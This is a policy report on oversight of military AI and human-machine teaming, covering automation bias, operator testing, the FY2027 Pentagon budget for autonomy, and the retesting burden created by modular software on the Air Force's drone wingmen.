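Speed and volume are the most commonly cited obstacles to catching a machine's mistakes. Henley (2025), in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy*, reports that machines in the second DASH experiment produced recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as human-only teams. More options are useful only if someone has time to compare them. Shereshevsky gives the example of a traditional targeting process that finds 100 legitimate targets a year and an AI system that finds 50 a day. One analyst working 250 days a year could spend two and a half days on each target from the traditional process, but under ten minutes on each target from the AI system.

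A system can handle high volume by showing people less, but this also hides errors. War on the Rocks (2026) describes a "triage trap", in which the software filters out competing possibilities and shows the commander only the target it ranks best. The commander may review that target carefully and never learn that a better candidate existed.

A reliable machine can also lead people to check it less carefully. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The invented numbers below illustrate how this could weaken a safeguard.

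| Situation | Wrong recommendations per 100 | Share the operator catches | Wrong ones that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediocre AI, alert operator | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| Good AI, trusting operator | 2 | 10% | 1.8 |
| Same good AI and operator, unfamiliar conditions | 10 | 10% | 9 |

The good AI is the better purchase in ordinary use because the team makes fewer errors overall, even though the operator catches almost none of the AI's mistakes. But when an enemy changes tactics or the weather worsens, the good AI is as bad as the mediocre one, and the operator has lost the habit of checking it.

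Operators who rely on automation can lose the skills they need when it fails. In 2009, ice on Air France Flight 447 disrupted its speed readings and the autopilot switched off. The crew stalled the aircraft and, amid many alerts, failed to recognise the stall. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita note that automation has made flying much safer but has given pilots fewer chances to practise taking over in difficult moments. A fighter pilot who spends a year sending high-level orders to a drone wingman could be similarly unprepared to take over if its autonomy fails.

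It can also be unclear who is responsible for checking the machine. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know* warns of "accept-and-forget thinking", in which leaders assume that the machine has already vetted the answer. Its designers may have assumed that a leader would check it. Sometimes someone other than the operator makes the important choice. Kahn and colleagues think early reports about Lavender, an Israeli system that helps generate targets, were probably wrong to say that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike. In their account, its use reflected the confidence levels that commanders had agreed to accept, in which case more careful operators would have changed little.

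When people trust a machine too little, they often have an understandable reason. Where most alarms are false, as at the quiet border post in the earlier example, ignoring them becomes a reasonable habit, but a dangerous one when a real threat arrives. Making the machine more sensitive so that it misses fewer threats can make this worse by raising more false alarms.

### When people do improve results

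People help most when they have information the machine lacks. The bird photographs are the clearest laboratory example. The Army planner's creek bed is the military equivalent, because better route software would not help if nobody had entered information about the rain.

Operators also need an independent way to check the machine's output, and time to use it. The cadets could compare each easy image with a guide. An operator who sees only a label and a confidence score can do little except decide how much to trust the label.

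Dividing the work may be better than asking a person to approve everything. In *AutoAnalysis*, teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. The earlier meta-analysis found no significant effect from dividing the work, but only three of its experiments assigned the parts in advance. In more than 95% of the systems it covered, a person made the final decision after getting the AI's input. Militaries tend to describe human control similarly, so most of the discouraging evidence concerns the arrangement they favour. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that these comparisons are exploratory and don't establish causes.

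The evidence on explanations is mixed. Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis, were associated with better human performance in the 2026 one, and closed the trust gap in the Israeli experiment. Kahn and colleagues warn that simplistic or mentally taxing explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. A buyer should therefore test whether an explanation helps operators reject wrong advice, since operators may like it for other reasons.

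*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the conditions for oversight are largely fixed once a system is fielded, so certification should come before contract award. Patriot and Aegis suggest that the conditions are less fixed than this, because the Army and Navy used doctrine and training to get different behaviour from similar systems. But training cannot show an operator the alternatives that the software has filtered out.

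### What this means for a contract

An interface test should include deliberate mistakes. Testers would mix wrong recommendations into realistic work, at the pace and volume the unit expects, and count how many the operators accept and how many correct ones they reject. They would also leave out some alarms, to measure how often operators miss a problem the system didn't flag, and test the AI and the operators separately, to see whether the team does better than either. The amount of human review is also worth recording. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* compares two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points, so they would look almost identical on a specification sheet, but one needed about a third more human review to reach the same reliability target (39.2% of its work, against 29.6%).

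The contract should also specify how operators will spend the training hours that manual takeover requires. Operators need to practice with the system's known failures, practice regularly without the system, and reach a minimum score in both before they qualify. The supplier should provide a simulator that can reproduce the failures and hand over its own test results, including the bad ones, so that operators know under which conditions to distrust the system.

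Retesting after updates is the hardest term to negotiate. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita recommend requalifying users when the technology requires it, and the Boeing 737 MAX shows why. Boeing added flight-control software without explaining it well to pilots, and in the two crashes and one near miss that followed, pilots didn't respond as the company had assumed. Hegseth's 30-day deadline for new commercial models could expose military operators to similar changes several times a year.

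The retest need not take long. Suppose a new model has pushed a unit's operators from accepting 8% of wrong advice, the cadets' rate, to accepting 18%, the public's rate. Testers would need about 180 wrong recommendations for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. If one recommendation in 20 is wrong, each version would need 3,600 recommendations, or 30 hours of operator time at 30 seconds each. The real number would be somewhat higher, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. Planting more errors would save time, but operators would soon start to expect them.

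Thirty hours of testing fits within a 30-day deadline if someone is available to do it. Staff may not be available, since the Pentagon's responsible AI office had filled only three of its ten posts in February 2026 (Military Times, 2026). The contract would also have to require the supplier to keep the old model running until the new one passes, so that a unit that finds a problem can switch back.

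## How are human-machine teaming programmes funded?

Retesting a team after every software update takes money as well as staff. Published US defence totals don't list human-machine teaming separately but include it under broader headings such as drones, autonomy and AI. For fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, the Pentagon asked for most of the money under these headings as a one-off payment outside the annual budget. Congress had not approved that payment by early December.

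### What the Pentagon asked for and what it got

Each year the armed services committees in Congress authorise defence programmes and the appropriations committees fund them. The US defence department looks to the armed services committees more for policy guidance than for funding, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY27 NDAA Highlights*. For fiscal 2026, negotiators agreed on a $900.6 billion authorisation bill, $8 billion above the budget request, as Defense Daily's *Lawmakers Unveil Final FY ‘26 NDAA With $8 Billion Topline Boost* reported. That total covers all of defence and doesn't show how much was for AI.

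In July 2025 Congress added another funding route. Republicans used reconciliation, a procedure that lets certain tax and spending laws pass the Senate with a simple majority, to give the department $152.4 billion directly. This one-off money can make comparisons between years misleading. The annual request for 2027 is about $242 billion above the 2026 base budget, but only $91 billion above the 2026 total including the one-off money, according to Washington Technology's *How Congress Is reshaping the Pentagon’s FY27 spending plans* (2026).

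Totals for AI and autonomy are even harder to compare, because each is based on a different definition of what counts. The four below all describe the fiscal 2027 request and come, in order, from MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*, Inside Government Contracts' *The Pentagon's New Sub-Unified Command for Autonomous Warfare* (2026), DefenseScoop, and The Cipher Brief's *Pentagon's Bet on Autonomous Warfare*.

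| Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $102.5 billion | Next-generation technology and autonomous systems in the one-off request, including $53.6 billion for drones and $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure |
| Close to $74 billion | Drones and counter-drone systems |
| $58.5 billion | AI and a project to link the services' command networks |
| $54.6 billion | The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) alone |

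The totals overlap, so adding them up would count some money twice. The last is the request for DAWG, a partner in the voice-controlled swarm contest. DAWG had $225.9 million the year before, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Signals New Autonomous Warfare Sub-Unified Command*, so the request is about 240 times as large. That ratio doesn't measure growth in the Pentagon's total planned spending on autonomy, because the services already had their own drone programmes and the Air Force still requests money for its drone wingmen separately.

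Nearly all of DAWG's increase depended on a new reconciliation bill. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Ties Autonomous Warfare Plans to Uncertain Reconciliation Funding* (2026) reports that House members passed a budget resolution with room for only $60 billion of defence money, mostly for munitions and current conflicts. Senate appropriators then moved nearly $69 billion of the one-off request into their annual bill, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*. Their draft provides $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone work, including an additional $3 billion for DAWG.

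In early December Russell Vought, the White House budget director, acknowledged that reconciliation was probably no longer an option and spoke of "different vehicles", according to Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path*. The two chambers had also not agreed on totals for the annual bills, and the government faced a possible shutdown on 11 December, Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’* reported. If the Senate's $3 billion is enacted, DAWG will get about a twentieth of what it wanted, but more than thirteen times its 2026 budget.

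The form of funding affects safety, as does the amount. A one-off payment suits a purchase such as a batch of drones, but training operators, running trials with planted errors and requalifying crews after an update cost money every year. House appropriators called the reliance on reconciliation "risky and uncoordinated" and argued that recurring purchases belong in annual bills. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* adds that stopgap laws extend annual funding but not reconciliation money.

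One-off money can be more flexible, though. Gabe Camarillo, a former Army under secretary who now works for the contractor KBR, points out in ExecutiveGov's *Hurst* that Congress didn't divide the 2025 money into the usual spending categories, so an office could spend it on trials as easily as on aircraft. But Senate appropriators complained that almost a year after the law passed, the department had obligated (legally committed) only half of the money. By the end of September 2026 it had obligated 97.5%. If the two counts cover the same money, the department committed about $72 billion in the last three or four months. An office facing that kind of deadline can sign a production order much faster than it can design a trial with operators.

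### From Replicator to a command

The organisations meant to spend this money keep changing. The Biden administration began Replicator in 2023 to field drones quickly and in large numbers. DAWG, managed by Special Operations Command, succeeded it in 2025. In mid-2026 Hegseth placed DAWG, the Defense Innovation Unit and the counter-drone task force under the new portfolio manager for unmanned systems, who reports to Deputy Secretary Steven Feinberg, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

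On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which is to start by 1 October 2027. An interim team called Project Agincourt will prepare it (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Two weeks later another official said that DAWG would join a new task force inside Special Operations Command (UA.News, *Pentagon incorporates DAWG into new autonomous warfare group*).

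The US military services normally buy the equipment that combatant commands use. Hegseth wants the new autonomous command to have "service-like authorities" so that it can buy and deploy autonomous systems itself, which requires a change in the law. *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems* (Air & Space Forces Magazine) reports that a Senate provision would permit such a command, but support in the final authorisation bill looked tenuous in early December, according to *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* (Defense Daily). Myers (2026), in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*, reports that the start-up money was also supposed to come from the doubtful reconciliation bill.

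In a memo of 30 November, Project Agincourt's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, wrote that if Congress doesn't legislate, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Congress wouldn't need to vote on the delegation, so its main remaining check would be its control of the money.

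It is hard to say for now who controls these budgets. Strasiser answers directly to Hegseth as Agincourt's chief operating officer, but reports to Feinberg as portfolio manager for unmanned systems. Newsinfo.ru's *В США затеяли перестройку военных сил* reports that the services kept the largest uncrewed aircraft programmes, including the drone wingmen, though it is a Russian news summary and so a weak source on Pentagon budgets. It also cites Mark Cancian of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, who warns that "drone" covers everything from a $500 quadcopter to a $150 million reconnaissance aircraft, which makes the new command's powers difficult to define.

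Putting buyers and users under one commander could improve safety, since operators would find faults sooner. Ding traced a Patriot failure to poor contact between Army users and software contractors, and Project Agincourt is meant to bring those groups together. But a commander who needs a drone by a certain date would also control the money for the trial that might delay it, and so would have more reason to field the drone despite its faults. A trial budget that the commander couldn't redirect would reduce this conflict of interest.

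### Annual budgets for software that keeps changing

The Pentagon released its 2027 budget request in April 2026. A programme office that wanted the request to include money for retesting a model released that autumn had to ask before the model existed. Hegseth's 30-day deadline for new commercial models makes this mismatch worse, because budgeting takes years.

Congress also divides money by purpose, into what officials call "colours". Research money pays for development and testing, procurement money for buying finished equipment, and operations money for running it. Research money generally expires after two years, procurement money after three and operations money after one.

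Software fits these funding categories badly. Suppose an update leads a unit's operators to accept more wrong advice from the system. Redesigning the display could count as research, buying new simulators as procurement, and retraining the crew as operations. An office with procurement money but no research money could buy more licences but could not redesign the display.

Section 1511 of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would require the department to rewrite its financial rules so that any of its main appropriations could pay for software at every stage of its life. A subcommittee put the text forward in May 2026. The Senate Armed Services Committee also promises faster software procurement in its own summary, but only in general terms.

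Appropriators had already refused a broader version. In January 2026 they said they saw "no new or compelling justification or quantitative analysis" for merging the categories, according to Federal News Network's *Congress pushes back on parts of DoD's acquisition reform agenda* (2026). The department had run pilot projects but hadn't given Congress enough data to show that they worked better. War on the Rocks reports that lawmakers have also complained that the department doesn't use the flexible powers it already has.

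Section 1511 was still undecided at the end of November, when Congress was negotiating the final bill (Huber, 2026, *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who’s Checking the Strategy?*). Even if the section passes, appropriators could restrict it in their own bill.

Merging the budget categories could improve safety or harm it. The office in the example could fix its display at once. But an office under pressure to field a system could just as easily move money from testing to licences, and Congress would find that harder to see, because the research account is one of the few places where testing money appears. A sensible compromise would be to merge the categories and require each programme to report what it spent on testing and training.

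Some funding is already available outside the annual budget cycle. ExecutiveGov's *Emil Michael's 6 Critical Tech Areas* (2026) reports that APFIT, a fund for speeding innovative technology into service, delivered more than $800 million across 32 projects in a year. In his January memorandum, Hegseth also promised to use a "Joint Acceleration Reserve", money withheld from other budgets, to speed up AI. Funds like these can support a promising product between the prototype stage and a regular budget line, a stage at which many products fail. They are less useful once the product reaches soldiers, because it still needs money for continued training and software updates, and nobody is obliged to provide that money until the product has its own budget line.

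The published totals don't show how much of this money goes to testing, assurance or human factors, and there appears to be no public figure for these programmes. The closest is the prize money for the swarm contest, which is worth up to $100 million. ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* reports that evaluators in the contest consider whether the software reduces the operator's workload. But the prize is for the whole product, so it is a poor guide to spending on the human side. The House text would authorise regional test hubs, but the clause itself doesn't specify an amount. Without a figure, Congress can't tell whether safety work is keeping pace with the drones or whether an office under pressure has cut it.

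### Paying for use

Hegseth's January memorandum gives AI offices another reason to favour speed. According to the Department of War, he ordered its AI office to create measures of "AI system usage and mission impact". Those measures will "principally" determine which capabilities keep their funding. The office must also rank AI projects by speed and impact every month.

There are good reasons to tie funding to use. Defence departments buy plenty of software that nobody uses, and usage logs are cheap, quick to collect and hard for suppliers to dispute. A sudden fall in use may also be the first sign that soldiers have noticed a tool making mistakes. Under the old system, a failing product could survive for years because its budget line continued.

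Use and safety can conflict. Suppose planners send 100 requests to each of two tools. One declines 15 because the data look unlike anything in its training. The other answers all 100 and gets six of those 15 wrong. The log records 85 uses for the first tool and 100 for the second, so the tool that guessed looks more successful. Meeting McDermott and colleagues' requirement that a machine warn operators about its limits would therefore cost a supplier money under this rule. The hasty operator in the earlier example would also look better, clearing 360 alarms an hour against the careful operator's 120.

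Measures of use also undervalue tools that are rarely needed. Software that warns a pilot of a lost link may sound an alert twice a year, so it would look useless on a usage chart.

"Mission impact" could correct for some of this, since the tool that guessed would score worse on a count of good outcomes. But impact is much harder to measure than use, because few AI tools are deployed in combat in a given month, and an error that an operator catches leaves no visible outcome. An office that must report monthly will probably rely on usage figures.

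Use is also weaker evidence that AI software helps when commanders have another reason to use it. Hegseth ordered a review of the resources of any exercise that doesn't "meaningfully incorporate" AI and autonomy, so a unit that wants to protect its exercise budget will use the software whether or not it helps. ExecutiveGov reports that the department's AI user base grew nearly twentyfold in a year, which shows that access spread fast but not that people made better decisions.

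Project Agincourt has chosen a similar measure. In an open letter described in *Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), West and Strasiser say they will judge success by how fast an operational problem gets a fielded solution that can scale. They also write that "urgency does not excuse imprecision", but their measure does not account for precision.

Hegseth applied the rule to the memorandum's AI acceleration efforts, so a weapon with its own budget line, such as a drone wingman, may fall outside it. Congress can also fund or cut a tool regardless of its score.

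He left it to the AI office to define the measures, so the office could make them safer without a new order. It could count how often operators accept planted errors, and stop penalising a tool for declining a request it can't handle. Both changes would need a budget for regular trials.

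## What does modular buying do to the assurance of AI?

The number of trials a programme needs depends partly on how often its parts change, and the Pentagon buys modular systems so that it can change parts often. This can weaken assurance, the evidence that justifies relying on a system in use, because swapping a component can make earlier test results out of date. But the openness that makes the swap possible also helps assurance by letting the government test, monitor and replace a faulty component without its maker's help.

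### What Congress and Hegseth require

Programmes that follow the modular open systems approach (MOSA) don't have to open every interface, since a weapon can have thousands of physical, power and data connections between its parts. *Weapon Systems Acquisition*, a January 2025 report from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), recommends open standards where a module is likely to change or fail, or where different systems must work together. AI software easily qualifies because it is likely to change.

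The main motive for modular buying is to avoid depending on one supplier. Operating and maintaining a weapon accounts for about 70% of its lifetime cost, according to GAO, so a company that alone can upgrade its product has bargaining power over the buyer for decades. With open interfaces, the department can make companies compete for each upgrade and replace one part instead of redesigning the whole weapon.

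U.S. law requires every major defence programme that entered technology or system development after 1 January 2019 to use a modular open systems approach (MOSA) "to the maximum extent practicable". The stated purposes are incremental development, competition, innovation and interoperability. Safety isn't among them, though a programme can still use modularity for safety. A related section of the U.S. Code requires the official in charge of a major programme that uses MOSA to confirm two things in writing before system development begins. The programme must have clearly defined its main interfaces, and the government must have arranged to obtain the necessary intellectual property.

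The defence act for fiscal 2026 tightened the definition, so programmes must now provide non-proprietary, machine-readable interfaces, War on the Rocks reports. Congress left out the "right to repair" language that some members wanted. Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* warns that contractors may still face requests for broader data rights, even for commercial products. These rights matter for assurance because a buyer can have a fully documented interface and still be unable to repair the software that connects to it.

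In a January 2026 Department of War memorandum, Hegseth set a practical test of openness by telling managers buying AI to publish interfaces and documentation "sufficient for third-party integration without prime contractor support". (The prime contractor holds the main contract and usually makes the aircraft or vehicle.) He wanted the department to be able to replace components "at commercial velocity". He also called for eliminating "blockers" to activities including testing and certification. He may have meant faster tests or fewer tests, which would have very different effects on a programme that changes its software several times a year.

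### What the auditors found

GAO reviewed 20 programmes that began after Congress passed the MOSA requirements in 2016, and 14 reported using the approach to at least some extent. Others said they hadn't used it because of the extra cost and time of the design work. The count of 14 is self-reported, and GAO chose the programmes by type and service, so it isn't an estimate for the whole department.

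None of the 20 programmes had formally analysed the costs and benefits of modularity, because department policy didn't require it. GAO worried mainly that officials focused on short-term costs would overlook the long-term savings. Without that analysis, officials could also overlook long-term costs, such as retesting each new combination of parts, because they have no obvious place to record them.

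GAO made 14 recommendations, and the department agreed with all of them. GAO's 2026 updates listed three as closed, all concerning written guidance. The other 11 remained open, including all four addressed to the Air Force, which expects to finish by March 2027. The Air Force's recommendations include coordinating modular designs across programmes and working out what resources the work needs.

In June 2026 a department representative told GAO that it was not pursuing methods for estimating MOSA's costs and would focus on making the approach a core part of contract solicitations. The department also planned to stop setting MOSA requirements in policy and instead have its acquisition leaders state a clear expectation. Moving away from policy requirements has some merit, because the Pentagon first encouraged open systems in weapons electronics 30 years ago and repeated policies since then haven't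 produced consistent results. GAO objects that an expectation doesn't ensure that anyone has weighed the costs and benefits for the particular system.

An expectation is also hard to enforce. "Declaring MOSA is easy, enforcing it is not," Alan Shaffer and Erik Peterson are quoted as saying in Breaking Defense (2026). GAO found in 2023 that programmes using the approach didn't consistently plan to verify it before important decisions such as starting production. A programme that skips this step may learn only when it tries to change suppliers that its "open" interface doesn't work for outsiders.

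### Drone wingmen, with the software sold separately

The Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme is the clearest public case of modular buying applied to an AI teammate. In 2024 the service gave General Atomics and Anduril contracts to develop the aircraft. That July it also chose five firms to build the autonomy software (Albon, 2024, *Air Force picks five firms to build autonomy package for drone wingmen*). General Atomics' aircraft first flew in August 2025 and Anduril's in October (AVweb, *Air Force Awards Uncrewed Fighter Contracts*).

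Each drone runs two kinds of software. Flight autonomy, which includes the autopilot, handles the basics of flying. Mission autonomy, or the "AI pilot", turns an operator's broad directions into specific manoeuvres and governs the flight software (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash*, 2026). The Air Force's Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA) is a standard for connecting mission software to an aircraft. On Open Arsenal's web page *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*, officials advertise moving software between aircraft "in hours rather than months" and sending new behaviours to the entire uncrewed fleet at the same time.

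In February 2026 the U.S. Air Force announced that the standard worked across companies. Its *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* said that Collins, part of the defence group RTX, and Shield AI had "started semi-autonomous flight testing", with Collins on General Atomics' YFQ-42 and Shield AI on Anduril's YFQ-44. The announcement was premature for Shield AI and Anduril, which had not yet flown together, as Defense One's *Flight tests validate mix-and-match approach to robot-wingman autonomy* reported at the time. Only Collins and General Atomics had done so, in a four-hour YFQ-42A flight that used Collins's Sidekick software under a ground operator.

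Anduril's head of engineering, Jason Levin, said his company had been working "in very close collaboration" with Shield AI for several months to prepare their flight, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Integrates Open-Architecture for Mission Autonomy on CCAs* (2026). Under Hegseth's standard, Shield AI should be able to do this preparation without Anduril. Swapping software may well take hours once a company has fitted it to an aircraft, but the first fitting evidently took months and the aircraft maker's help.

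In a later flight, the YFQ-44A switched from Shield AI's Hivemind to Anduril's own Lattice in midair, according to Open Arsenal's summary of a magazine report.

### A crash, then production contracts

On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off in the California desert. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to an autopilot that miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The review did not fault the mission autonomy software, which is separate from the autopilot. The company corrected the autopilot, and YFQ-42A flights resumed on 21 May.

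The autopilot was new, and General Atomics had designed it for hard, fighter-style manoeuvres. The company's president, David Alexander, said its standard autopilot had flown close to 700,000 sorties and the new one about 43. He added, "The customer says move quick, and we're moving quick" (Trimble, 2026, *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*).

Timothy Helfrich, the officer in charge of the Air Force's fighter portfolio, said the response supported the service's choice "to accept acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk", according to Breaking Defense. He has a point, since losing an uncrewed prototype in testing is far better than losing a fielded drone beside a crewed fighter. Having two designs also kept the programme going, because airmen could continue to fly Anduril's YFQ-44A while the YFQ-42A was grounded. But the Air Force awarded General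 Atomics its production contract on 17 June, less than four weeks after the repaired aircraft returned to flight. At that pace, risks the service meant to confine to testing could carry over into production aircraft.

The June awards covered both aircraft, and the service plans to buy more than 150 of them by the end of the decade. Anduril, RTX Collins and Shield AI are competing to become the primary software provider. Whichever company wins, the service can license software from any company in the pool at any point in the six years, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. The pool also includes General Atomics, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, and all six companies must comply continuously with A-GRA.

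Two companies in the pool also build the aircraft. One of them, Anduril, is competing to supply software for both its own drone, the YFQ-44A, and its rival's. Anduril will know things about the YFQ-44A that aren't in any interface document, which gives it an advantage over Shield AI and Collins. If competitors keep needing Anduril's help to make their software work on the YFQ-44A, the aircraft isn't yet open in Hegseth's sense.

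Testing has continued since the awards. Lattice software received the target data in the YFQ-44A's July missile shot, according to *Air Force CCA Program Gets Names, Targets 500 Aircraft by 2032* (2026) on Primary Ignition, an investors' site and a weaker source than the Air Force. General Atomics' drone was flying with crewed fighters by September, according to Trevithick's *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters* (2026), but real teaming trials were still to come. The Air Force also planned to take its drones to Emerald Flag, their first large exercise, according to Trevithick's *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise* (2026).

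Shield AI said in November that its Hivemind software was used in the October flight in which an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A. The company also claimed that the software had flown several drones in formation and carried out air combat tactics with them (Defense Daily, *Hivemind Enabled Drone Teaming for USAF CCA Last Month, Shield AI Says*). On 1 December, Stassis reported the first missile shot from a drone wingman's internal weapons bay (*YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*, 2026). Helfrich had said in September that the Air Force was "getting close" to its software choice (Shephard Media, *US Air Force CCA programme to achieve multiple milestones*, 2026), but the service doesn't appear to have announced one by early December.

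Evidence about the mission software is therefore spread over different combinations.

| When (2026) | Aircraft | Mission software | What the test showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | YFQ-42A | Collins's Sidekick | The drone followed a ground operator's commands for over four hours |
| Between February and June | YFQ-44A | Shield AI's Hivemind, then Anduril's Lattice | The software could change during a flight |
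| July | YFQ-44A | Lattice, by one report | The drone fired a missile after a human authorised it |
| October | YFQ-44A | Hivemind, according to Shield AI | The drone followed an F-22 pilot's directions |

If the reports are right, one company's software supported a missile shot and another's took orders from a fighter pilot. Both results are encouraging, but neither shows that one drone can do both jobs with the same software. The four tests cover three of the six possible pairings of two aircraft with three vendors. (Open Arsenal's summary of another magazine report may mean that Sidekick and Hivemind have each flown on both aircraft, which would raise the number to five.)

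### Parts that pass separately can fail together

A vendor can prove that its software complies with A-GRA, and an aircraft maker can prove that its autopilot works. Together these results show that the parts will connect, but not that the drone will behave as the pilot expects, because each part is built on assumptions about the others.

Suppose a company tunes its mission software on a drone that can hold a 6 g turn, then moves the software to a drone whose autopilot allows only 4 g to protect the airframe. At 250 metres a second, a level quarter turn takes about 6.8 seconds at 6 g and 10.3 seconds at 4 g. (The time is πv / 2g√(n² − 1), where v is the speed, g is gravity and n is the load in g.) The software orders a turn timed to finish in under seven seconds, but the autopilot correctly enforces its limit. Although both parts have met their specifications, the drone is still turning when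 a crewed fighter enters the space it was supposed to have left.

These limits are invented, but they illustrate a real mechanism. Alexander explained that designers protect the aircraft by putting limits on commands, and that scaling those limits with speed gets "really complicated". A well-designed interface would pass the current limit to the mission software, which could then plan a wider turn. So it matters a great deal whether an interface standard covers only the data format or also behaviour, such as limits, delays and what each part does after a fault.

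The April crash shows that flight software depends on the airframe's physical properties, though it is not an example of this kind of failure because the fault lay inside the autopilot. Weight and balance change with fuel and weapons, and the programme intends to swap payloads as well as software, so an autopilot tested with one missile load needs checking with the others.

The crash also shows how little a short run of flights can prove. If a new combination of aircraft and software flies 43 times without an accident, testers still can't rule out an accident rate as high as one flight in 15, at the usual 95% confidence. They would need about 3,000 accident-free flights to rule out a rate above one in 1,000. Nobody will fly every pairing that often, so testers have to rely on simulation and on arguments that results from one pairing apply to another. Those arguments get weaker the more the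 pairings differ.

Updating the entire fleet at once also risks giving every drone the same fault. If only one drone in a formation has a fault, the others can compensate, but drones running the same faulty release may all fail in the same conditions. Releasing an update to a few aircraft first would catch some faults, but it would mean having several versions in service.

### Counting the combinations

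Two drone types and three software vendors give six pairings. If each vendor issues four releases a year and every release has to work on both drones, testers have 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 new pairings to check every year. The drones also have to work with crewed aircraft. The F-22 has already directed a drone, and The Aviationist names the F-35 and the future F-47 as other partners. With three crewed types, testers have 72 new combinations to check every year.

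The release rate and number of crewed types are illustrative, and the Air Force hasn't published a retesting plan in these terms. The number of vendors is a policy choice that changes the count considerably.

| What the Air Force keeps in use | Calculation (vendors × aircraft × releases × crewed types) | Combinations a year |
|---|---|---|
| One primary vendor on both aircraft | 1 × 2 × 4 × 3 | 24 |
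| A primary vendor and a tested reserve | 2 × 2 × 4 × 3 | 48 |
| The three vendors now competing | 3 × 2 × 4 × 3 | 72 |
| All six vendors in the pool | 6 × 2 × 4 × 3 | 144 |

In a closed design, where each aircraft flew only with its own maker's software, there would be two pairings and eight new ones a year, or 24 with three crewed types. Under these assumptions, open competition among three vendors triples the retesting, and a single primary vendor for both aircraft returns it to the closed design's level.

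At 72 combinations a year, a new one would need testing about every five days. The operator's time is the smaller part of what testing requires. The planted-error trial described earlier needed about 30 hours for each version, so 72 trials would take 2,160 hours, a little more than one person's working year. But that estimate was for checking alarms at a desk. Trials of a drone wingman need qualified fighter pilots, good simulators and sometimes flying hours on a crowded test range. If each combination took a team two weeks from preparation to report, the Air Force would need about three teams working all year.

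The count leaves out the updates that aircraft makers will make to their autopilots, as General Atomics did after the crash. If each of the two makers did so twice a year, every update would affect three vendors and three crewed types, adding 36 combinations for a total of 108. A pilot may also direct more than one drone, and two drones drawn from the six pairings could form 21 different mixes.

More aircraft are also coming. Northrop Grumman's Talon Blue has flown (Rogoway, 2026, *Northrop Grumman's Talon Blue Collaborative Combat Aircraft Has Flown*), and the company hopes to win part of the future fleet. Up to six designs could go forward in the programme's next round (Novelly, 2026, *Up to six designs could move ahead*). Most may never enter production, but each new aircraft type that does would add 36 combinations a year if all three vendors had to support it.

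Not every change needs a full trial. A release that corrects a spelling mistake on a maintenance screen shouldn't take two weeks to test, but one that changes how the drone breaks off an attack probably should. Testers could also try only three of the six combinations of aircraft and crewed type in each release, chosen so that both aircraft and all three crewed types appear at least once. That would cut the annual total from 72 to 36, but it would miss faults that appear only in an untested combination. The department could also ask vendors for two releases a year instead of four, which would halve the count but leave known problems in service for longer.

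The vendor shouldn't be the only one to decide which changes count as significant. It is hard to judge how much a neural network's behaviour will differ from the size of the change made to it, because retraining on a small amount of new data can affect responses to other inputs.

### A new partner in the same aircraft

Technical tests don't measure whether the pilot understands the new software. A standard can define the order "hold here" and ensure that every vendor's program accepts it, but the programs may still differ in how far they let the drone drift, how soon they abandon the position when the drone is threatened, and whether they alert the pilot first. Pilots learn this behavior by flying with the drone, so a pilot used to one program may wrongly predict what another will do.

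This is an inference from what researchers know about people and automation, including the 737 MAX crashes. Public accounts of the drone wingmen concentrate on whether the software ran after a swap and offer little evidence about how quickly operators adjusted to it. The mid-flight change from Hivemind to Lattice was an impressive engineering result, but a pilot in a fight would end up working with a different teammate from the one they started with.

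Training could deal with much of the problem if the changes were modest and someone planned for them. If each vendor issued four releases a year and each release took two hours in a simulator to learn, a pilot would spend eight hours a year keeping up with one vendor and 24 with three. The service could reduce this time by standardising the behaviours that pilots rely on most, such as what a drone does when it loses its link, and letting vendors compete on everything else. That would limit innovation in the standardised behaviours, which seems acceptable for the few where a wrong guess could cause a collision.

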